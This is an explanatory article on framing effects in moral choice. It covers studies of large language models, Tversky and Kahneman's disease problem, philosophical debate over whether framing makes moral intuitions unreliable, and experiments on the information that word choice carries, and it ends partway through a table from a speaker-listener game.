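# Framing effects in language models' moral choices: errors or rational inference?

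## What does it mean for rewording to change a moral choice?

A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by describing the same facts in different words. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people for more than forty years. Researchers now look for them in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many people ask these systems for moral advice. The effects are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what they show about a model's judgement, because there can be good reasons as well as bad ones for a choice to change with the wording.

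Suppose an outbreak is about to affect 600 people, and someone must choose between two response programmes. In one wording, the safe programme saves 200 people for certain, while the risky programme has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the other wording, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme, while the risky programme has a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, and otherwise everyone dies. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave both versions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, after giving it a few cards with extra details. It chose the safe programme in all 90 runs of the "saved" version and in 66 of 90 runs of the "die" version. The extra details mostly favoured the safe programme, which may have kept the difference small. Without cards, across four topics of the same design,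 GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 100% of runs with gain wording and 38% of runs with loss wording.

The usual complaint about such a result relies on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice. The strictest common reading of "equivalent" is logical equivalence, which means that each description entails the other. For example, 85% of patients survive at least five years after a treatment if and only if 15% die within five years. The outbreak wordings come close to this standard, but they are logically equivalent only if everyone not saved dies and "200 people are saved" means exactly 200, not at least 200. Chandramouli and Gernand note that their two versions may not read as exact complements, because the "saved" version never mentions what happens to the other 400.

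### The disease problem

The outbreak dilemma closely resembles the most famous problem in the study of framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine the United States preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another of 155 chose between C and D.

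| Wording | Programme | Consequence | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A | 200 people saved | 72% |
| Lives saved | B | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that none are | 28% |
| Lives lost | C | 400 people die | 22% |
| Lives lost | D | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 do | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, as are B and D, but support for the sure programme fell from 72% to 22%. Every programme saves 200 people on average, so the expected number of survivors gives no reason to prefer one over another. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

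They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, the level they treat as neutral, and each additional life makes a little less difference than the one before. The word "saved" prompts people to start from 600 dead and count upwards. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. The word "die" prompts them to start from nobody dead and count downwards, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. Prospect theory adds that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight compared with a certainty. This widens the gap, because it makes the chance of saving everyone less attractive in the "saved" wording and the risk of losing everyone less off-putting in the "die" wording.

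As a description of people this works well. As a standard for rational choice, its authors thought, it would be hopeless. The standard theory of rational choice under risk, expected utility theory, gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and recommends the option with the highest total. Write u(n) for the value of n people surviving. Preferring A to B requires

u(200) > ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0),

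and preferring D to C requires exactly the opposite inequality. No choice of values satisfies both, because the values attach to survivors and not to sentences about survivors. (Each student saw one version only, so the contradiction lies between two groups of similar people. It would take a separate test to catch one person in it.)

One might respond by loosening the theory, as economists had already done in other cases. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), explained why they thought this would not work here. They listed four principles behind expected utility theory:

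- Cancellation: ignore any circumstance in which the options have the same result.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C.
- Dominance: take an option that is never worse and sometimes better.
- Invariance: let different descriptions of the same problem lead to the same preference.

Many theorists had given up cancellation, and a few had given up transitivity, to account for how people actually choose, but none had given up invariance. Most theories do not state invariance because the way they define the options already assumes it. An accurate description of people's choices must allow framing effects, which a theory of how people ought to choose must forbid. Tversky and Kahneman therefore concluded that no single theory could serve both purposes.

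Their best argument for being so strict comes from the 1981 experiments, in which 150 people made two decisions about money at once. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. Framing the choice as two separate decisions therefore led most people to pick a worse pair, which was clear once the amounts were added up.

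The disease problem has no such giveaway. Tversky and Kahneman compared it to seeing two mountains from different places: if their relative height seems to change, at least one impression must be wrong, even if you cannot tell which. Someone can measure the mountains, but Tversky and Kahneman admitted that it is not obvious which preference to abandon in the choice between programmes. They also said that such reversals are not "necessarily irrational", since searching for other ways to frame a problem takes effort, which is a softer position than the one often attributed to them.

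### Four kinds of rewording

Experiments on language models use several kinds of rewording, which should be considered separately. A gain or loss rewording, as in the outbreak example, keeps the options the same but changes whether they are described by how many survive or how many die.

A polarity pair is two versions of a question about the same action, one the reverse of the other. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that might override a patient's refusal of treatment. One prompt proposes that the hospital should override the refusal, the other proposes that it should not, and the model agrees or disagrees with each. To compare the answers, researchers flip one of them, so that disagreeing with "should not" counts on the same side as agreeing with "should". A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun,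 2026), treats those two responses as logically equivalent, though they are not quite. As *Framing Instability* acknowledges, someone who thinks the hospital may override the refusal but has no duty to do so can consistently reject both proposals. Flipping one of those answers makes this coherent view look like a contradiction.

Changing the narrator keeps the events the same but alters who tells them, or how much the telling takes a side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Logical equivalence fits this kind of rewording least well, because "I shouted at my sister" and "a woman shouted at her sister" may report the same event, but only the first comes from the person who shouted.

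Another kind of rewording changes only the formatting, such as which option comes first, whether the labels are A and B or 1 and 2, or whether there is a typo. Other kinds of rewording can also include formatting effects. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page. Suppose a model tends to say "no", and does so both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. The model would seem to have changed its mind about the action, but it may only have a habit of saying "no".

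### Why a model can disagree with itself

A language model composes an answer about an outbreak piece by piece rather than looking up a stored opinion. It uses the text it receives, called the prompt, to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text and then from post-training, in which developers use example answers and ratings to make some kinds of response more likely. Every word of the prompt is part of the calculation, so in principle changing any word can change the answer.

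The draw also involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the software always takes the most likely continuation, and at higher settings it sometimes takes less likely ones. Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1.0 so that repeated runs could differ, and ran each version of each scenario 30 times at each limit on the number of cards. GPT-4.1's answer to the "die" version is therefore a proportion, with the safe programme chosen in 66 of 90 runs. The rewording changed how often GPT-4.1 chose the safe programme, but it still did so in most runs.

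A changed answer alone doesn't show that the rewording caused the change. Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes after a rewording. This should be compared with the noise floor, the rate at which the verdict changes when the model gets an identical prompt again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured noise floors of 4% to 13%. Small surface edits to the text produced a flip rate of 7.5%, which is largely what one would expect from running the same prompt twice.

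Turning the temperature down does not make framing effects go away. When Elkins and Chun ran some of their reversed questions with no randomness, the models were no less sensitive to the wording. This makes sense, because if one wording gives an answer a probability of 55% and another gives it 45%, a model at temperature zero will flip every time. Temperature zero removes random variation between runs, but it can also make a slight lean look like a total reversal.

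### Three verdicts on a shift

A shift that is real and well above the noise is not necessarily a fault. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that description invariance implicitly depends on two assumptions. One is that a rational chooser's preferences are complete, so that for any two options either one is better or they are exactly equal. The other is that the choice of wording gives the chooser no information relevant to the decision. A shift can deserve three different verdicts, depending on which of these assumptions hold.

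If both assumptions hold, the shift is normally an error. One of the two programmes is better by whatever values GPT-4.1 acts on, and the word "die" gives no reason to think otherwise, so at least some of its runs ended in the wrong choice. McKenzie and colleagues note an exception in a footnote. The problem's designers gave both programmes the same expected number of survivors, so someone who cares only about that number can choose either one under either wording without inconsistency.

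If the wording does carry information, the shift may be a reasonable inference. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive, rather than that 15% die, may have chosen that version because the treatment does better than the usual one. The two statements are logically equivalent but not information equivalent, because a listener can learn something relevant from which one the speaker chooses. It is less clear how this would work for the outbreak, where each version describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths. Mentioning deaths would have to suggest something that favours the gamble in particular, and McKenzie and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has established that it does.

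The remaining verdict is that the choice is permissible. Some values leave two options unranked, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. It is then fine to choose one today and the other tomorrow, and letting the wording decide does no more harm than flipping a coin. Chandramouli and Gernand come close to this view when they say that neither option is correct in general, given the scenario text alone.

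The same numbers, 90 out of 90 and 66 out of 90, fit all three verdicts. A higher flip rate would not settle which is right, because errors and rational inferences can both produce large or small shifts. The kind of rewording helps a little. The order of the options, for example, gives little information about an outbreak, so a shift caused by formatting alone is unlikely to be a rational inference. It could still be a permissible choice if the model's values don't rank the options.

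### Errors and mistakes

Even a clear error in an experiment may not mean that people judge badly outside it. In *Errors and Mistakes*, the psychologist David Funder (1987) distinguished errors from mistakes, which his colleagues tended to conflate. He defined an error as a judgement of a laboratory stimulus that departs from a model of how people should judge it, and a mistake as a wrong judgement in the real world. Researchers can learn something about the process behind a judgement by finding an error, but they need separate evidence to show whether that process usually serves people badly.

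His best examples are visual illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two lines converge towards the top of the page like railway tracks running to the horizon, with two short bars of equal length drawn across them. The upper bar looks longer. On paper, that is an error. But in a real landscape, if a nearby object and a distant one cast images of the same size on the eye, the distant one is larger. The visual system is applying a rule that works almost everywhere except on flat drawings. McKenzie and colleagues add the case of a man who lost his sight at the age of three and regained it through surgery forty years later. He was not fooled by a similar illusion, in which two identical tabletops appear to have different shapes, but he also had lasting trouble seeing the three-dimensional world.

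Funder thought that experiments on social judgement, like the drawings, could produce responses that were sensible in one way and wrong in another. In one study, people read essays in favour of Fidel Castro, learned that the writers had not chosen their side, and still guessed that the writers favoured him. Taken literally, the essays were no evidence of the writers' beliefs. But the experimenter had handed over an essay and then asked about its author's opinion, and in ordinary conversation people give you information because it bears on the question. The readers' guess may have been a sensible response to the whole situation, even if it was wrong for the part the experimenter had in mind.

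In an experiment, the researcher decides which version of a prompt the model sees, so "saved" or "die" reflects nothing about the outbreak. In ordinary use, the person who wrote the prompt had some reason, perhaps a poor one, for wording it that way. A model that reads something into the wording could therefore make errors in the experiment but give either good or bad advice in ordinary use. Elkins and Chun describe two users who present the same facts, one asking whether they should do something and the other whether they should not, and who get confident but opposite advice. If the phrasing reflects a real difference in what the two users know or want, the model may be serving both of them well. But if one of them just happened to phrase the question negatively, at least one may well get worse advice than they should have, which would be a mistake in Funder's sense.

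## Does wording make people's moral judgements unreliable?

Philosophers often test a moral theory by asking whether it agrees with people's judgements about particular cases. If those judgements depend on a case's wording, they are poor evidence for or against a theory. This worry has led psychologists and philosophers to look for framing effects in judgements of right and wrong, as well as in choices between policies like those in the disease problem.

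### Rewording the trolley problem

In a dilemma called Switch, a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen. Pulling a lever would send it down a side track, where it would kill one person instead. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas of this kind with a "kill" wording and the other half versions with a "save" wording but identical outcomes. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the wording described it as saving the five than as killing the one.

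Later experiments on trolley cases have had conflicting results. In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, 591 undergraduates each received a positive, neutral or negative wording, and the wording affected their judgements. But the 1,040 participants in *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* made similar choices under both wordings of a trolley dilemma, and a further test confirmed that any effect was very small.

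### Philosophers do no better

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases changed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even though philosophers know these cases well and have practice in reasoning about them. They then tested expertise under more favourable conditions in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two trolley cases and then two problems modelled on the disease problem, one with "saved" wording and one with "die" wording.

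In the first of these two problems, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, a gap of 47 percentage points. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, a gap of 40 points. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Order mattered too. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people gave pulling the lever in Switch an average of 3.2 if they judged it first. If they had already judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the path of a runaway boxcar, the average was 4.2, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. (Many philosophers call this a framing effect as well, but changing the order leaves the description of each case alone, so "order effect" is clearer.)

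Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the others and showed effects of the same size. Philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects, or that they already had stable opinions, were no less affected. However, one 2012 finding did not replicate. The order of the cases had also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

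Schwitzgebel and Cushman considered whether the experts might be responding to a relevant difference between the wordings. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make both choices sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this, because when people saw a wording second, their answers moved towards those given to the opposite wording when it came first. If the words alone were responsible, the order should not have mattered. This evidence is not decisive, since someone who has just read both versions may realise that the numbers are meant to be exact.

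### From framing effects to unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong built an argument on results like these in 2008. Its target is moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps, which come to this:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.
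2. Wherever framing effects sway our intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects sway our intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to be aware of this influence.
5. So in those situations our intuitions are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.

The second step depends on consistency. Suppose someone would call pulling the lever wrong after reading "kill" and not wrong after reading "save". The act is the same, so at least one of the judgements is false, even if we don't know which. A way of forming beliefs that regularly produces such pairs must regularly produce false beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that an intuition needs some independent support before we rely on it, not that all moral judgements are unjustified.

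Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is hasty. We also make mistakes about what we see, but we still trust our eyesight. The reliability of a moral judgement depends on how likely it is that the framing determined it, and she says that Sinnott-Armstrong never worked out that likelihood.

### How many people would change their answer?

Demaree-Cotton illustrates her calculation with an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man called Nick sells a car and lies about a defect. Participants rated the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she concludes that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of giving a different answer in the other order and a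 78% chance of giving the same one.

Across the statistically significant effects Demaree-Cotton collected, the chance that a person would give the same answer under a different framing averaged 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% probability of error as an example of one that is clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably good enough for a belief to count as justified until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

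The weakness of the calculation is that it compares two groups of people. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that such a difference does not give the probability that the framing determined a particular person's answer. The car example shows why. Some people may have gone against the trend, calling the lie to the friend worse only when the friend came first. Call their share *x*. The share who went with the trend must then be 22% + *x*, so the share who would change their answer is

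22% + 2*x*.

Demaree-Cotton's figure assumes that *x* is zero. But 12% of people in the stranger-first group did not rate the lie to the friend as worse, so *x* could be as high as 12%. The share who would change their answer could therefore be between 22% and 46%.

The 80% figure measures consistency, which is necessary for reliability but doesn't guarantee it. People who would change their answer are right in one order and wrong in the other, so if both orders are equally common, they are wrong half the time. That alone makes between 11% and 23% of all answers wrong. Everyone else could be right both times or wrong both times, and the experiment doesn't show which.

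The estimate depends as much on which studies are included as on the arithmetic. Nearly all the effects in Demaree-Cotton's table come from changing the order of cases. She leaves out the "kill" and "save" experiment and the disease problem because they asked people what to do, not what was morally right. By her method, the 47-point gap among philosophers in the 2015 study means that only 53% would have given the same answer under both wordings, below the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong considered clearly inadequate. Still, there is a good reason to treat choices separately from judgements. Calling the same act both wrong and not wrong is a contradiction, but someone who thinks both programmes are permissible can choose either without contradicting themselves.

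Demaree-Cotton is more convincing when she questions how far the results generalise. Experimenters mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view. Outside moral psychology, framing effects tend to shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes. Nobody has shown that a change of wording would lead people to approve of torturing a child. But she admits that people may face several framing influences at once in ordinary life. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of determining an answer, at least one would do so about 49% of the time. She knew of no research on whether they combine in this way.

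### Later evidence

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. They looked only at wordings that described options by their good or bad outcomes. In experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, so the groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22.

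McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgements are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their averages are close to hers. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to roughly 60% saying yes under one wording and 40% under the other. By Demaree-Cotton's method, 80% of people would then give the same answer to both. The corrected effect corresponds to roughly 55% and 45%, which would raise that figure to 90%. The main disagreement is therefore over what can be inferred about individuals from such a gap, and how much unreliability is too much when a moral mistake could have serious consequences. The sample is also narrow, since 207 of 243 effect sizes came from the disease problem or a modified version of it.

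Researchers have to ask the same people twice to find out how many of them change their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgements. But people also change their answers when the wording stays the same, so a study of this kind needs to measure how often that happens as a baseline.

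In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, then asked again about a week later, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14% of judgements switched between "should do it" and "should not do it". The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so these were not just small movements around the middle. But 46% of people reversed none of their judgements.

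Few of these changes seem to have come from careful thought. When participants answered a third time, those who had already changed a judgement were more likely to change it again, and only 16% reported changing their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. This supports Sinnott-Armstrong's general worry about intuitions, but it also means wording is not the only cause of unreliable judgements.

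The later studies support Sinnott-Armstrong's view that the problem exists, but they don't show that most moral judgements would change with the wording. They most strongly support his modest conclusion that people should check an intuition before relying on it when a lot is at stake.

People can correct some of their inconsistent moral judgements when they reconsider them. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In the first round, 62% of the pairs received different ratings, although even a one-point difference on a six-point scale counted. When people saw both cases on one screen and answered again, they fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% when they saw the cases separately. Asking them directly whether their first answers were consistent had no clear further benefit.

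The philosophers who had to pause and imagine other descriptions showed no such improvement, so seeing the two cases side by side may matter. Another person may also help, because Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* that people notice inconsistency more readily in someone else's judgements than in their own. Becoming consistent doesn't guarantee a better answer, since someone can do it by giving up the judgement that was right.

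### Do "kill" and "save" state the same facts?

The argument from framing effects works only if both wordings describe the same moral facts, as they seem to in Switch. Pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, so "save" and "kill" are both accurate, and Demaree-Cotton points out that all the participants knew that five would live and one would die. A person who objects to killing has the same reason to object under either wording. If "save" makes that person forget the objection, the change in judgement is hard to defend as a response to different facts.

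Other pairs of wordings differ in moral meaning. "Kill" implies that someone is responsible for a death, which "die" does not. Many people think killing is worse than letting someone die, so for them "400 people will die" and "the officials will kill 400 people" are different moral claims, even though the number of deaths is the same. The disease problem uses "die", so it is a cleaner test of framing than a problem that uses "kill".

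Making a description more complete can cause the same problem. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which Kusev and colleagues asked people to choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. Earlier versions had usually asked a yes-or-no question about only one course of action. The new wording made people more willing to sacrifice the one. It states what happens to everyone under each option, but it also describes doing nothing as sacrificing five people, a description many would reject. The extra information may have changed people's minds, or the word "sacrifice" may have done so by making inaction sound like deliberate harm.

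This also affects the meta-analysis. McDonald and colleagues required equivalent wordings to have the same expected value. That test compares outcomes, so a pair could pass even if one version describes killing and the other describes letting die. They acknowledge that some supposedly equivalent wordings may convey different information, and say that researchers would have to settle this case by case. Even in Switch, where both verbs are accurate, a speaker who chooses "kill" may be hinting at disapproval, and a listener who trusts the speaker's judgement has some reason to take that disapproval into account.

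## When does a choice of words carry information?

A listener can take "kill" as a hint of disapproval only if people who disapprove of an act use the word more often than people who don't. More generally, if speakers chose at random between two wordings that state the same facts, listeners could learn nothing from the choice. But speakers usually have reasons for their wording, even if they are not aware of them, and a listener can infer those reasons from the words.

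Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, two of the psychologists who later argued that framing effects are often not errors, introduced a standard called information equivalence in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two descriptions must meet this standard before a framing effect counts as evidence of irrationality. They fail it if the wording leaks information, meaning that a listener can infer something relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one description rather than the other.

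### Why logical equivalence is not enough

If two statements entail each other, whatever follows from one also follows from the other. Someone who knows that 85% of patients survive for five years can therefore work out everything that someone who knows that 15% die within five years can. This seems to imply that they should make the same decision, but logical equivalence may not be enough to guarantee that.

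Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality* (2008), accept this argument but deny that it applies to framing experiments. Participants learn the survival rate because somebody tells them, so they also learn how the speaker worded it. The fact that the speaker said "85% survive" is not logically equivalent to the fact that the speaker said "15% die", and different conclusions can follow from each.

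One of their examples is a cup that is a quarter full. It is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. These descriptions are true in the same circumstances, but if someone used the last one, you might well infer that there was a second cup.

Sher and McKenzie therefore replace the usual version of description invariance with a less demanding one, which requires the same decision only when descriptions are information-equivalent. Checking the arithmetic is then not enough to show that a framing effect is irrational, and researchers also have to find out how people choose their words.

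### Cups and dice

McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson began to study this question in 2003 with a four-ounce measuring cup filled to the two-ounce line. McKenzie and colleagues report that speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had previously been empty. The earlier water level was the speakers' reference point. People tend to mention whichever quantity is above its reference point, so they mention the water if someone has been filling the cup and the empty space if someone has been draining it.

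Sher and McKenzie found the same habit with dice. Some participants had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had one with five black sides and one white. Each person rolled the die six times and described the result. Among people who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks is more than expected from the first die but fewer than expected from the second.

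Listeners draw information from such word choices. In another experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Although both cups now held the same amount, people were more likely to choose the one that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questionnaires suggested that they did not know what the experiment was testing, so they probably did not reason it out.

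When a speaker described a new treatment as having a "50% survival rate" rather than a "50% mortality rate", listeners were more likely to infer that fewer patients had survived under the old treatment. That information would be relevant to a patient choosing between the two treatments.

Speakers' habits are not perfectly reliable, however. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Speakers’ choice of frame based on reference point*, repeated the cup experiment with 200 Japanese adults and found the same pattern. They then ran two experiments in which people saw a picture of a nearly full or nearly empty glass before describing a different, half-filled one. The first picture was unrelated to the second glass but still affected whether people called the second glass half full or half empty. When asked to explain their wording, none of the 150 people in one experiment mentioned the earlier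 picture, and only six of the 240 in the other did. A speaker's wording can therefore reflect something irrelevant they just saw, and a listener can't easily tell when it does.

### Recommendations between the lines

A speaker's choice of words can also reveal their opinion. In a 1989 experiment by Duchon and colleagues, participants acting as managers gave a research team a larger budget when told that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when told that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie tested whether people describe good teams by their successes. They described a team to participants as either superb or hopeless, with the same success rate in both cases, and asked them to report its record to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to describe the team by its successes when it was superb.

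A reference point does not easily explain this result. The superb team had more skilled researchers, but it also took on harder projects, so it was not obvious whether its success rate was high or low for a team of that kind. Sher and McKenzie think the successes stood out more to people when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes can therefore infer that the speaker probably thinks well of the team, which amounts to an implicit recommendation.

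People also infer recommendations from other features of a choice that seem neutral. Some countries register everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, while others register only those who opt in. The options are the same under both systems, but McKenzie and other colleagues found that when donation was the default, people were more likely to infer that policymakers held a moral opinion, namely that people ought to be donors.

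### How far should a belief move?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a listener should learn from a wording. Suppose a doctor describes a new treatment to a patient who doesn't know how well the standard one works. Let C be the claim that the new treatment beats the standard one. The following numbers are invented. The patient starts out thinking that C has a probability of 0.5. Doctors say "survive" 80% of the time if C is true and 50% of the time if it is false, and otherwise they say "die". If the doctor says "survive", the patient's belief in C should become

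P(C | "survive") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62.

If the doctor says "die", it should become

P(C | "die") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

If the patient wants the new treatment only if it is more likely than not to be the better one, they should accept it after hearing "survive" and refuse it after hearing "die", even though the doctor's statistics are logically equivalent. The patient's choice would then show a framing effect, but they would not be making an error.

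The direction of the update doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C by the probability of the wording if C is true, divided by its probability if C is false. This ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for "survive" and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for "die". With only two wordings available, if one is more likely when C is true, the other must be less likely. The two wordings therefore move the listener's belief in opposite directions, unless the listener was already certain.

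Doctors in the example use "die" less often than "survive", so "die" is more informative and changes the patient's belief more. McKenzie and Nelson found something similar with real listeners. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is less common than "half full". Listeners were more likely to infer that a "half-empty" glass had been full than that a "half-full" glass had been empty.

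We can apply the rule to numbers from the dice experiment. Suppose a listener knows that the rolls were three black and three white, and thinks black was equally likely to be the rare or the common colour on the die. If the speaker reports the number of blacks, the listener should be about 70% confident that black was the rare colour, since 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70. That is a useful clue, but a listener who guessed that black was rare would still be wrong about three times in ten.

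### From inference to judgement

Even if speakers' word choices reveal information and listeners pick it up, something else could still cause the framing effect. "Survive" is a more pleasant word than "die", and perhaps people prefer things described in pleasant words. In 2017, Leong, McKenzie, Sher and Müller-Trede tried to separate these explanations by describing a basketball player as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots.

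One group of participants read one of these descriptions and rated how valuable the player would be to a team, and those who read "made" gave higher ratings. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores, and those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. A third group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, along with an estimate for typical players taken from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly if that estimate came from someone who had read "made". The inferences were therefore enough to produce a framing effect without one-sided wording, although this doesn't prove that they produced the whole effect in the first group.

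A second experiment found that people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect when judging the player. They showed as large an effect as everyone else when judging a medical treatment, so they were not better at resisting wording in general. The effect for the player was probably smaller because they already knew how often a typical player scores and had less need to guess it from the wording. Another possible explanation is that they had firmer opinions about basketball players.

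### When the wording stops being informative

If listeners respond to wording because speakers choose it for a reason, they should stop responding when they know there was no reason. In the invented example, a computer that picks "survive" or "die" at random makes both ratios equal to 1, so the patient's belief should stay at 0.5. *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020) tested this with 439 students who imagined recruiting players for a basketball team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report shots made or shots missed, and others read that a computer had chosen at random. The size of the framing effect did not differ detectably between the two groups.

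In two further experiments, a friend described a package of ground beef with a torn label. When only "85% lean" was legible, the friend had an obvious reason to say "lean" that had nothing to do with the beef's quality. The wording still affected people's ratings to about the same extent. The effect also didn't grow when the friend chose the description that was missing from the label, even though that choice should have been more revealing.

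These results count against the view that listeners carefully work out why a speaker chose a particular wording. Leong suggests that the inference is fast and mostly unconscious, so people cannot easily combine it with what they know about how someone chose the words. Sher and McKenzie had already compared it to seeing a slight smile on someone whose mouth turns up because of a nervous disorder. You may know about the disorder and still get the impression that the person is happy. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that "missed" and "fat" just sound bad.

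Responding to wording that you know is random is an error. It isn't necessarily a mistake in Funder's sense, because a habit of trusting people's wording could still work well in ordinary conversation, where words are rarely chosen at random.

Most framing experiments don't tell participants that the wording is random, so participants have some reason to treat it as informative. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the doctor chose the wording in the usual way and a 50% chance that a computer picked it at random. With the same invented numbers, the patient's belief should still move, but only to 0.57 after "survive" and 0.41 after "die".

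People did adapt when they had something to gain from it. Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, put 146 students into pairs to play a guessing game. The speaker saw two partly filled cups and described one of them, the target, by either how full or how empty it was. The listener, who saw only this message, guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the listener scored for a correct guess and the speaker for a wrong one. Leong gives the results in the dissertation:

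| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker says "full" when the target is fuller | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker says "full" when the target is emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |

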